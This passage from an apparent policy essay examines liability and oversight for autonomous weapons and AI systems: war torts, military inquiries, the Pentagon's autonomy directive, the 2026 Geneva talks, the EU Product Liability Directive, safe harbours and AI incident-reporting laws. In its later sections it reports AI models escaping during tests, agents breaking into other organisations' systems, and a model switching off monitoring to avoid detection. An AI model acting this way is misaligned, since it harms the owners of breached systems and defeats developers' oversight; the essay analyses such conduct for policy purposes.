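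The word "violation" also creates a problem, because if a mistaken strike by a well-tested drone breaches no rule, it isn't a war tort and strict liability doesn't apply. Defenders of the proposal could say that a weapon that attacks civilians violates the law whatever its users expected, but states would surely contest this. Crootof's second article called *War Torts*, published in 2022, avoids the problem by proposing that states pay for civilian harm from lawful acts as well as unlawful ones. The law professor Michael Reisman suggested something similar in the 1990s, as Crootof noted in 2016.

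The wider version would give an army a reason to prevent accidental deaths even after it had met its legal duties. It would also cost much more, since it would cover deaths that a commander foresaw and the law allowed. A rule limited to autonomous weapons would cost less, but it would lead to arguments over how to classify deaths. If a person had pressed a button to approve the strike, the state could call the deaths a human mistake.

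Secrecy would make even a strict rule hard to apply. A family might not know whose drone hit the bus, and the army would hold the logs. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines that its warships struck in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice let Britain rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the area. A tribunal could do the same for a claimant when a state withheld its drone's logs. The state would then have reason to save the logs whenever it expected them to clear the weapon.

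Enforcement is a more serious weakness. Albania lost that case and didn't settle the debt until the 1990s. Most countries can also avoid a court by refusing consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent to the International Court's jurisdiction in 1985, during a case brought by Nicaragua. Crootof acknowledges that states have shown little interest in international tort law. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage across borders, but few have entered into force. A government that expects expensive mistakes from its drones has even less reason to accept liability for them.

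Human Rights Watch objects that paying victims without establishing fault isn't accountability, because it neither punishes anyone nor deters future harm. It has a fair point about punishment, but the claim about deterrence seems too strong, because a large enough bill can change what a buyer demands from its suppliers, as the drone fleet example suggests. However, governments may respond less to these costs than companies do, especially if the treasury pays and the officers who skipped the tests keep their budget.

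### Inquiries without a court

*Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Dickinson, 2018) argues that this debate overlooks "administrative accountability", meaning the inquiries, discipline and reforms that a military or other government body can order for itself. An inquiry doesn't have to prove intent, and it can lead to a reprimand for one officer, new training for a whole unit or a change to the weapon's software. Dickinson also expects the people who run such procedures to become experts who spread respect for the law inside the organisation.

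An accident in 2003 shows the value of this approach. During the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing its two crew. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radar missile, and the soldiers had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A British board of inquiry found several fixable causes, including overly broad criteria for recognising such missiles and a lack of communications equipment that would have given the battery's crew a better picture of the sky. A criminal court asking whether the soldiers meant to kill two allies would have had no reason to examine those causes.

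But ten days after the first accident, while the war continued, another Patriot unit killed an American navy pilot. An inquiry that takes a year is too slow to stop the same software error from recurring within days.

Dickinson accepts that everything depends on officials being willing to investigate, and thinks criminal or tort liability will sometimes be more appropriate. The Patriot accidents killed allied airmen, whose governments wanted answers. Foreign civilians usually have less influence, and an inquiry doesn't entitle their families to anything. An inquiry matters to the developer mostly because the military is a repeat customer. The developer could lose the next contract if investigators blame its software, but that also gives it a reason to blame the crew.

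### Tests before the weapon is used

Because payment after a failure gives developers so little incentive to test, duties to test beforehand matter more. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons when studying, developing, acquiring or adopting them, so a review can begin while the design is still easy to change. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and doesn't have to anticipate every possible misuse. An error that appears whenever the drone patrols a busy road occurs in normal use, so a reviewer should want figures on it.

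Software updates make it harder to decide when to review a weapon, because an update that changes how the drone recognises vehicles makes it a different weapon from the one reviewed last year. States that take the duty to review weapons seriously treat a significant modification as a new weapon, but only a minority of states have told others that they have a regular review procedure.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It doesn't ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", along with realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. Designers must reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures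 that could lead to unintended attacks. After software changes, testers must check that safety features still work. Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons twice, before development and before use.

These rules address the problem that remains under *Boyle*, because they make it harder for a developer to sell a weapon it hasn't tested. In the earlier table, the developer earned $100 million without testing only because the army would buy an untested drone. If the army refused, the developer would earn $91 million if it tested the drone and nothing if it didn't.

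The directive has some gaps, though. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military needs, which is when the military is most tempted to use untested weapons. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a person has selected, generally doesn't need that review. A developer could therefore add an approval button and face less scrutiny, even if the operator has only seconds to press it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions and says the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what counts as autonomous.

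The Pentagon also needs people to check the results, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth roughly halved its operational testing office, to 46 staff. Because the directive is internal policy, victims can't sue to enforce it, and a later secretary can rewrite it.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

A treaty could make such duties harder to drop. Countries have mostly discussed one under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and already restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the convention's review conference in November 2026, the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that on 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations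 resolution on the subject.

The conference settled for less. In the early hours of 21 November, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes a late draft that would have had countries "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they were removed by 3:30 in the morning.

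Løvold, writing for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, calls the result a failure. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called it a significant step forward, as quoted in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. Both agree that countries will now draft something. Countries have not decided what legal force it will have or whether it will cover testing or compensation.

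Ziegler reports that nearly 100 countries wanted to negotiate a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and others opposed a mandate for negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so any party can block an agreement. Countries that use the most autonomous weapons would pay the most under a duty to compensate victims, and any of them that belongs to the convention could veto that duty.

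## What does European law presume when the developer keeps the evidence?

When a household product injures someone, the developer usually holds the records. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, addresses this by requiring courts in some cases to presume that the product was defective. The developer then loses on that point unless it can prove the product was not defective.

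The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. It imposes strict liability. It also defines software as a product, which settles a question that American courts have left open. Under its preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them, software includes AI systems, even ones that customers use over the internet. Information isn't a product, however, so a company whose chatbot gives dangerous advice may argue that the harm came from information rather than software.

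### Which countries are ready?

A directive takes effect through national laws, and EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to pass them. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of all 27 members, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported on 4 December that Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill.

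These delays matter because a directive binds governments, not companies. In a country that is late in adopting the Directive into national law, an injured person generally can't invoke the new rules against a developer. Judges there must interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but they can't rewrite that law.

### A fire at the charging dock

Suppose a couple in Lithuania buy a household robot in early 2027 that charges at a dock. One night the developer, which makes both the robot and its software, sends an update that changes how the battery charges. Two nights later a fire starts near the dock. It burns one of the owners and destroys the kitchen and the robot. Neither the robot nor the developer's servers recorded the battery's temperature.

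By default, the couple must prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can fairly expect or that the law requires. The damage is obvious, but to prove the defect and the causal link, the couple need to know what the update did, and only the developer can tell them.

The developer can't escape by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. That is normally a defence, but it doesn't apply to a defect in software that the developer controls, including updates. A developer keeps control for as long as it is able to supply updates, and it can also be liable for failing to supply one that safety required. (A robot sold before the deadline would normally fall under the old law, although a substantial enough update may turn it into a new product.)

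### What the court can order

The couple can ask the court to order disclosure once they have presented enough evidence to make their claim plausible. A fire investigator's report and a message showing the date of the update might be enough. The developer must then hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", as far as is necessary and proportionate. That could include the update's code, battery test results and complaints from other owners. The developer may also have to write a new document organising what it already has, and the court can insist that it be easy to understand.

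This is a big change in countries where companies rarely have to produce internal documents. Reed Smith points out that communications with in-house lawyers aren't privileged in many member states. A developer that asks its own legal department to investigate a fire may therefore have to disclose the findings, while an American company would have a better chance of keeping them confidential.

But a court can't order a developer to hand over battery readings that nobody took.

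### When the court must presume a defect

If the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. Suppose tests had shown the battery overheating under the new settings, and the developer refuses to produce them. It would then have to prove that the robot was safe, which would be hard without the tests. The presumption therefore removes much of the benefit of hiding a document. It probably doesn't apply to a log that never existed, because the developer hasn't withheld anything at its disposal. Whether it applies to a log the developer deleted after the fire is less clear. The Directive doesn't require developers to preserve evidence, and it leaves it to national law to set any other penalties for failing to disclose.

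The court also presumes a defect if the robot didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the couple suffered. A requirement about overheating batteries would qualify, but one about privacy wouldn't. The legislators also considered missing records. The preamble extends this presumption to products that lack legally required means of logging their operation.

For AI systems, that legal requirement comes mainly from the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, which requires "high-risk" systems to record events automatically. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the Act's deadlines for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even after those dates, an ordinary household robot may not count as high-risk. The couple's developer would therefore probably not break any rule by keeping no logs.

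The couple's best argument is that the robot suffered an "obvious malfunction" during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The preamble's example is a glass bottle that explodes. As under the American malfunction doctrine, the couple wouldn't need to identify the fault. A robot that bursts into flames while charging is nearly as clear a case, but they must still show that the fire started in the robot and not in the wall socket. A log of the battery's temperature might have shown where it started, so the log's absence still helps the developer a little.

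This presumption is less useful when an AI system fails without any visible sign. A program that misses a tumour on a scan produces a report that looks like any other, and competent doctors miss tumours too.

Once the couple have established a defect, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes. Faulty charging software typically causes fires, so the developer would have to prove that something else caused this one.

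### If proof is too difficult

If the investigator can say only that the fire started within a metre of the dock, the malfunction is no longer obvious and the couple need a different presumption. A court must presume a defect, causation or both if the claimant shows that it is likely but, despite disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulty in proving it. The legislators mention machine learning as one source of difficulty. The couple wouldn't have to explain how the robot's AI works or prove that their difficulties are excessive, although the developer could dispute those difficulties.

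The missing logs help the couple show that their case is hard to prove, but the couple still need other evidence that a defect is likely. For example, three other owners might have reported fires after the same update, or an expert might find that the new settings make the battery run hotter.

Nobody yet knows how much evidence makes a defect "likely". The legislators wanted courts to accept less than the high degree of probability that national law often requires, but they gave no figure. National laws implementing the Directive may also differ. According to Reed Smith, Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that is easier to satisfy than "excessive difficulties", although the Directive generally forbids countries to protect victims more or less than it does.

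### What a log is worth

These presumptions can make a log valuable to the developer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten fires a year start near a company's robots, each causing €1 million of damage. Logs would show that the robots caused two of the fires if the developer was careful, and eight if it was careless. Without logs, victims would win one case in ten under the ordinary burden of proof, and six in ten if courts often presume a defect.

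| | Pays with logs | Pays without logs, ordinary burden | Pays without logs, presumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | €2 million | €1 million | €6 million |
| Careless developer | €8 million | €1 million | €6 million |

Under the ordinary burden, both companies save money by keeping no logs. With the presumptions, the careful developer saves €4 million a year by keeping logs, while the careless one still saves €2 million by keeping none. The presumptions therefore encourage logging mostly among developers that expect the logs to clear them. A court might reasonably suspect a company that has no logs, but it can't presume a defect for that reason alone unless the law required the company to keep them. This is a good argument for making logs compulsory in any product that could start a serious fire.

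The figures leave out the fires that a developer could prevent by reading its logs, and counting them would make logging more attractive. The Directive also provides only for compensation, so a victim can't use it to claim punitive damages because of a bad test result. The heating developer in the earlier example was willing to test when it was strictly liable for compensation alone, as long as the building owners could usually win without its records. The presumptions bring European law closer to that condition, at least for accidents as obvious as a fire.

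### Blaming the owners

The Directive makes it harder for a developer to save money by blaming someone else. A court can reduce what the developer owes if the injured person was at fault, for example by failing to install a safety update, but not on the ground that a third party was also at fault. If the couple had carelessly left a towel over the dock and the fire burnt their neighbour, the developer of a defective robot would owe the neighbour full compensation, though national law might let the developer recover part of the money from the couple. In the Key Largo crash, by contrast, Tesla owed only a third of the compensation.

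A developer also can't protect itself just by listing every danger in the manual. The legislators expected companies to design for foreseeable lapses, including adults' lack of concentration and children's behaviour. So the developer has a reason to find out what happens when someone covers the dock, even if the instructions forbid it.

### Losses that the Directive doesn't cover

Only people, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the Directive. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. The couple can claim for a laptop that one of them uses for both work and films, but not for the work files on it or for the robot itself. If the fire spreads to a bakery downstairs, the baker can't claim for the ovens, because the Directive excludes property used only for work.

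The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy on their own either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. The shopkeeper in the party-supplies example would therefore get nothing for the false refund. He would also get nothing for his stock if the agent had destroyed it in a fire. A company that makes only shopping agents gains little legal benefit from keeping logs, because the presumptions hardly ever apply to the harm its products do.

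Free and open-source software is also exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells is liable for the software's defects, even though it may know much less than the developer about how the software behaves.

### Trade secrets

A developer can't refuse disclosure just because a document contains a trade secret. But the court must consider trade secrets when it decides how much disclosure is proportionate, and it can black out parts of a document or restrict who attends a hearing. The couple might therefore win with evidence that other owners never see.

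That is reasonable for the chemistry of a new battery, but it means the public learns less from the lawsuit. The Directive partly makes up for this by requiring countries to publish final judgments from their higher courts. A developer with something embarrassing to hide could still settle before a final judgment.

### Defects that nobody could have found

The developer's only defence based on ignorance is to prove that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. The legislators meant the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the company knew, so a developer can't use this defence just because it never tested its charging software. This rule is much better than liability only for known flaws, which discouraged the heating developer from testing.

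The defence may still protect companies when the whole industry is ignorant of a defect. If no robot company studies how charging software treats ageing batteries, and so nobody has a method for detecting the problem, each company could argue that the defect was undiscoverable. The first company to publish a reliable method would end the defence for itself and its competitors.

It is also unclear how the defence applies to software that learns. According to the preamble, a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The couple could argue that even if nobody could have predicted this fire, everyone knew the software might learn to do something dangerous. The developer would reply that the defect was the particular charging pattern, which no test could have revealed. If courts accepted that reply, developers of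 the least predictable systems would get the most protection. The preamble supports the couple but is not binding, while the defence is part of the binding text.

Countries can remove the defence under certain conditions. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it except for genetically engineered products. Selling the same robot could therefore be riskier in Finland than in Germany.

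### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

People whose losses the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault. In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Its articles, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, would have left each country to define fault.

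Suppose an AI hiring program rejects a qualified applicant because its developer trained it on poor data. Hiring programs are generally high-risk under the AI Act, so the applicant could have used the proposal's disclosure rules. If the developer had refused her request for evidence, she could have asked a court to order disclosure before she decided whether to sue. Once she had sued, the court could also have ordered the developer to preserve its records. If the developer had disobeyed, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

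She would still have had to connect the developer's mistake to her rejection, but the proposal offered another presumption to help. She would have had to show that the developer had broken a relevant duty, such as the duty to meet the AI Act's standards for training data, that this mistake had probably influenced the program's output, and that the output had harmed her. The court would then have presumed that the mistake caused the output, so she wouldn't have needed to trace how bad data had led to her rejection.

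The proposal would have helped the baker under the couple's flat less. Businesses could have relied on it, but courts could have ordered disclosure only for high-risk systems. For any other system, the baker would first have had to prove fault, probably without a log, and the court would then have presumed causation only if it was excessively difficult to prove.

In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone describes another weakness in the proposal. Its preamble suggested that the rules didn't cover harm "caused by a human assessment" when the AI had only given advice, so a company might have avoided them by having a manager approve each rejection. Frattone thinks courts could have closed this gap in cases where the manager had largely relied on the program.

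### Was the Commission right to withdraw it?

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it formally did so that October. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the consumer protection committee had called such a law premature and unnecessary. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed reluctance among national governments. Reed Smith also thought ordinary civil liability and the new product rules should be enough.

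The AI Act's fines can punish a company without paying anything to its victims, as Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the Parliament, points out. Opponents of new rules therefore have a weak argument about compensation when they also say that the Act is enough. The new product rules don't fill the gap either, since they exclude people like the rejected applicant.

A better argument for the withdrawal is that the proposal would have brought only modest improvements. It left fault undefined, and Frattone notes that companies would still have needed experts on each country's law. Frattone still thinks the proposal was worth having, because victims would have gained more from it than businesses. The power to order a developer to preserve its records would probably have helped most with missing evidence, because the Product Liability Directive contains no similar power.

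By late October 2026 the Commission hadn't proposed a replacement, but break-ins by AI agents that summer had revived the debate. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member from the centre-right, accused both groups of living on a different planet. OpenAI's Sam Altman has floated liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

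Van Sparrentak's proposal addresses a gap in the Product Liability Directive. A developer has a defence if it never put its model on the market or into service, which may be true of a model that escapes during a test. Even without that defence, the organisations whose systems the agents entered couldn't claim, because the Directive compensates only individuals. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI policy, said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run experiments that can cause harm.

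A 2024 study for the Parliament had already recommended a broader measure, a regulation on liability for software in general. It also discussed combining strict liability with liability for fault. A regulation would apply directly, without waiting for each country to pass its own law, so it would avoid one problem the Product Liability Directive now faces in Austria.

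## Can the law reward testing and disclosure without excusing harm?

The European presumptions make it expensive for a developer to withhold records, but searching hard for flaws does not reduce the compensation it owes. Legislators could reward testing and disclosure more directly by sparing a developer some of the legal consequences of the flaws it finds, but they would have to do so without leaving victims unpaid or removing the developer's reason to fix those flaws.

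### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes a version for AI agents in which developers would receive immunity in return for measures such as outside audits and published disclosures. In principle, companies would be more open if disclosure did not increase their liability.

Ohio has had a safe harbour for cybersecurity since 2018. If a business's written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, the business has a defence to claims that a data breach resulted from a lack of reasonable safeguards. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a safe harbour for AI, the RISE Act. It would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish technical documentation.

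A company can meet conditions like these with good paperwork even if its safety is poor. How much that matters depends on what the safe harbour protects the company from. In the earlier heating example, there is a 20% chance of a flaw that does $50 million of damage, a proper test costs $1 million, and repair costs either $20 million or $80 million. Suppose courts triple damages for known flaws, and a superficial test costs $100,000 and never finds anything.

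| Reward for testing | Developer's cost with a proper test | With a superficial test | With no test | Society's cost, given the developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 10.1 | 10 | 10 |
| No extra damages for known flaws | 8 | 10.1 | 10 | 8 |
| Full immunity | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |

With full immunity, the developer buys the superficial test and the building owners get no compensation. Stricter auditors who insisted on the proper test would raise society's cost to 11, because an immune developer has no reason to repair the flaw it finds. A safe harbour that removes only the extra damages works much better. The developer runs the proper test, makes the repair when it is worthwhile, and still compensates the owners. A superficial test gains the developer nothing, because without known flaws it has no extra damages to avoid.

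Haykel also discusses no-fault compensation, which could pay victims whom a safe harbour prevents from suing. The United States has had such a scheme for vaccines since 1988. It uses a tax on each dose to compensate people for certain injuries without proof of fault, and it largely protects manufacturers from lawsuits. But testing more carefully doesn't lower a manufacturer's tax, so the scheme depends on regulators to require trials.

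### Keeping repairs and research out of court

After an accident, a company may hesitate to fix its product for fear that jurors will treat the repair as an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence therefore stops plaintiffs from using a later repair to prove negligence or a defect. Plaintiffs can still use the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the company denies that it was.

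California's Supreme Court doubted that manufacturers need this protection. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), jurors had heard that the company switched a gearbox from aluminium to iron after an accident. The court allowed the evidence in a strict liability case, reasoning that a mass producer wouldn't risk many more injuries and lawsuits just to keep one plaintiff from mentioning a repair. That argument is persuasive for known defects but less so for research, because a company that hasn't studied a problem doesn't know how many lawsuits to expect.

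Many federal courts exclude evidence of a repair but admit the investigation that led to it. Congress gave hospitals more protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. If a hospital analyses an error and reports the analysis to a specialist safety organisation, plaintiffs generally can't obtain the analysis, but they can still obtain the patient's medical records. A similar rule for AI could protect engineers' discussion of why a model failed but not the transcript of the failure. With that protection, companies might write the kind of failure report that lawyers often discourage after cyberattacks.

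Shielding pre-release tests from use in lawsuits would be riskier. Ford's crash tests helped prove that its managers knew the Pinto's fuel system was dangerous. If plaintiffs couldn't use such tests, a company could find a dangerous flaw, skip a cheap repair and avoid punitive damages. A legislature could reduce that risk by ending the protection if the developer neither fixed nor disclosed the flaw within, say, 90 days.

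### When the log is missing

American courts can already penalise a party for destroying evidence, but only in narrow circumstances. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party had a duty to preserve them for a lawsuit and intended to deprive its opponent of them. The rule doesn't cover logs that a developer never kept. Even for lost data, intent is hard to prove, as the dispute over Tesla's collision snapshot showed.

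Florida has a stronger rule for hospitals. In *Public Health Trust v. Valcin* (1987), a patient said she couldn't prove her case without a proper record of her operation. The state's Supreme Court held that if missing records make it harder for a patient to prove her case, the hospital may have to prove that it wasn't negligent.

That rule relies on hospitals' duty to write such records. Yao would create a similar duty for developers of AI agents by making "forensic logging" part of their duty of care. A victim could then argue that a missing log was itself a sign of carelessness.

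In the earlier example of robot fires, a careless developer still saved money by keeping no logs when victims won six in ten of the unlogged cases. It would start keeping logs only if the inference were strong enough for victims to win more than eight in ten, and an inference that strong would make some blameless companies pay.

Logging also reduces users' privacy. In 2025 a court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, and the company objected on privacy grounds. For a purchasing agent, a record of payments and outgoing messages might be enough to settle most disputes, without keeping the user's private conversations. That compromise doesn't work when a chatbot is accused of encouraging suicide, because the evidence is in the conversation itself.

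### Lower penalties for companies that confess

The US Environmental Protection Agency can reduce fines for companies that find and report their own violations. Under its audit policy, it can waive the whole punitive part of a fine if the company found the violation through systematic checks, or 75% of that part if the company found it another way. The company must report the violation within 21 days, fix the problem and give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm.

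These discounts are large enough to matter in theory. In the earlier example of a company that monitors its staff, monitoring paid for itself only if the fine fell by about two-thirds. But Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in 2004 that, in practice, companies mostly used the policy to report minor violations, such as missing paperwork, while the agency's own inspectors found more serious ones.

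Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently inspected or taken action against them. This suggests that a discount works best when a company expects to be caught anyway. AI developers currently have less reason to expect this. The state laws described below also make it an offence to hide certain incidents, but not to have one, so there is no fine for the incident itself that a discount could reduce. Any credit would have to come from prosecutors, or from courts deciding punitive damages.

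### The aviation model

In December 1974 a TWA jet hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same high ground. They told their own airline, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to spread such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send confidential reports to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and NASA removes their names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports a violation within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension if the regulator discovers it separately. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and wasn't the pilot's second in five years. It also doesn't stop an injured passenger from suing, so the system excuses very little harm.

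Trout and colleagues recommend a voluntary, anonymised database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on this system, and compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. The database could collect events like the more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI, most of which the public knows little about.

Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. Trout and colleagues note that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so readers might easily guess who had reported an unusual break-in. The database's operators could delay publication and combine similar reports, but this would slow warnings to other developers. Individual engineers could also report, as pilots do, without waiting for their employer's lawyers.

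The word "inadvertent" would also need a careful definition. An engineer may leave a test connected to the internet by mistake, and the model may then deliberately break into a stranger's system. Immunity should depend on what the people did, because basing it on the model's behaviour would exclude the incidents that other developers most need to hear about.

### What the reporting laws cover

Some laws require developers to report incidents whether or not anyone sues. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act copies SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" almost word for word (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The EU AI Act has a broader list of harms.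 The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems, but developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents without undue delay.

| | California | New York | EU, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Death or injury from loss of control or from access to stolen model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by its model | The same | An "incident or malfunctioning" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law |
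| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having facts to support a reasonable belief, that one occurred | 15 days after becoming aware of it, and less for deaths and critical infrastructure |

A developer's incentive to investigate depends partly on when the deadline for reporting an incident starts. In California, a developer that suspects an incident could argue that it hasn't "discovered" one until it finishes investigating. In New York, a developer couldn't avoid the deadline by cancelling its investigation if it already had enough facts to reasonably believe an incident had occurred.

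A European developer doesn't have to decide whether its system malfunctioned or acted purposefully, because the duty to report depends on the result. The same is true of most incidents on the American list. The exception is harm from a catastrophic risk, which can raise the question of intent because the definition described earlier includes conduct that would be a crime if a human did it. But this category covers only disasters, and few developers would try to avoid reporting a disaster by arguing about what the model intended.

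The label does matter for deception. A developer must report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. If a monitoring program stops recording one night because of a bug, the developer has nothing to report, but it may have to report the gap if the model switched the program off to avoid being caught. The developer itself judges which of these happened, and it is more likely to blame a bug if it investigates only briefly. This rule is also the only part of the American definition that covers a near miss.

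The definition leaves out incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which California said didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered a model that acted autonomously without a user's request, if this demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, thinks the state should have kept the original version.

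OpenAI has since asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This definition works well here because it describes what the model did without requiring anyone to decide why.

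### What happens to a report

Both states keep incident reports out of public records requests. California also lets members of the public report confidentially, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. But neither law expressly bars a plaintiff from obtaining the developer's copy in discovery and showing it to a jury. New York's office must also consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can sue. A developer therefore has a reason to write as little as the law allows.

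New York offers some reassurance of a different kind. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, say the governor wanted to "dampen the sting of liability" by letting companies distinguish what they controlled from what third parties controlled. The law's final text preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible. This may make developers less afraid to report, but it also encourages them to blame their users in the report itself.

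Federal law has a better solution for transport accidents. Plaintiffs can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports in a lawsuit for damages, but they can generally use the underlying facts. If states protected AI incident reports the same way, a developer could explain a failure candidly while its logs stayed available to victims.

### Who does the testing?

Reporting laws work only if developers notice incidents, so compulsory testing also matters. SB 53 makes large developers follow the risk plans they publish but, as an analysis for the California Assembly points out, sets no particular standards for those plans. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first failure to follow its own plan, and up to $3 million for later ones. Such fines might lead a cautious lawyer to advise promising less in the plan.

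California and New York both considered requiring independent audits, then dropped the requirement. The California Legislature removed one that would have started in 2030, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final version has none either. Both laws require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but neither sets a minimum level of outside assessment. The EU requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them by red teaming, and a voluntary code of practice also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases.

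An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may be reluctant to find problems. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the pollution regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay the auditors from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that audits can be effective if the audited company doesn't control them.

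Copying the arrangement for AI would be harder, because AI tests, unlike smokestack readings, don't always have a right answer, and few people are qualified to test the most advanced models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California needs to strengthen its evaluation system and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One person who wrote the report has since joined Anthropic, and one who advised on it has joined OpenAI. With so few experts, keeping testers independent of the companies they test would be difficult.

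### Is liability enough?

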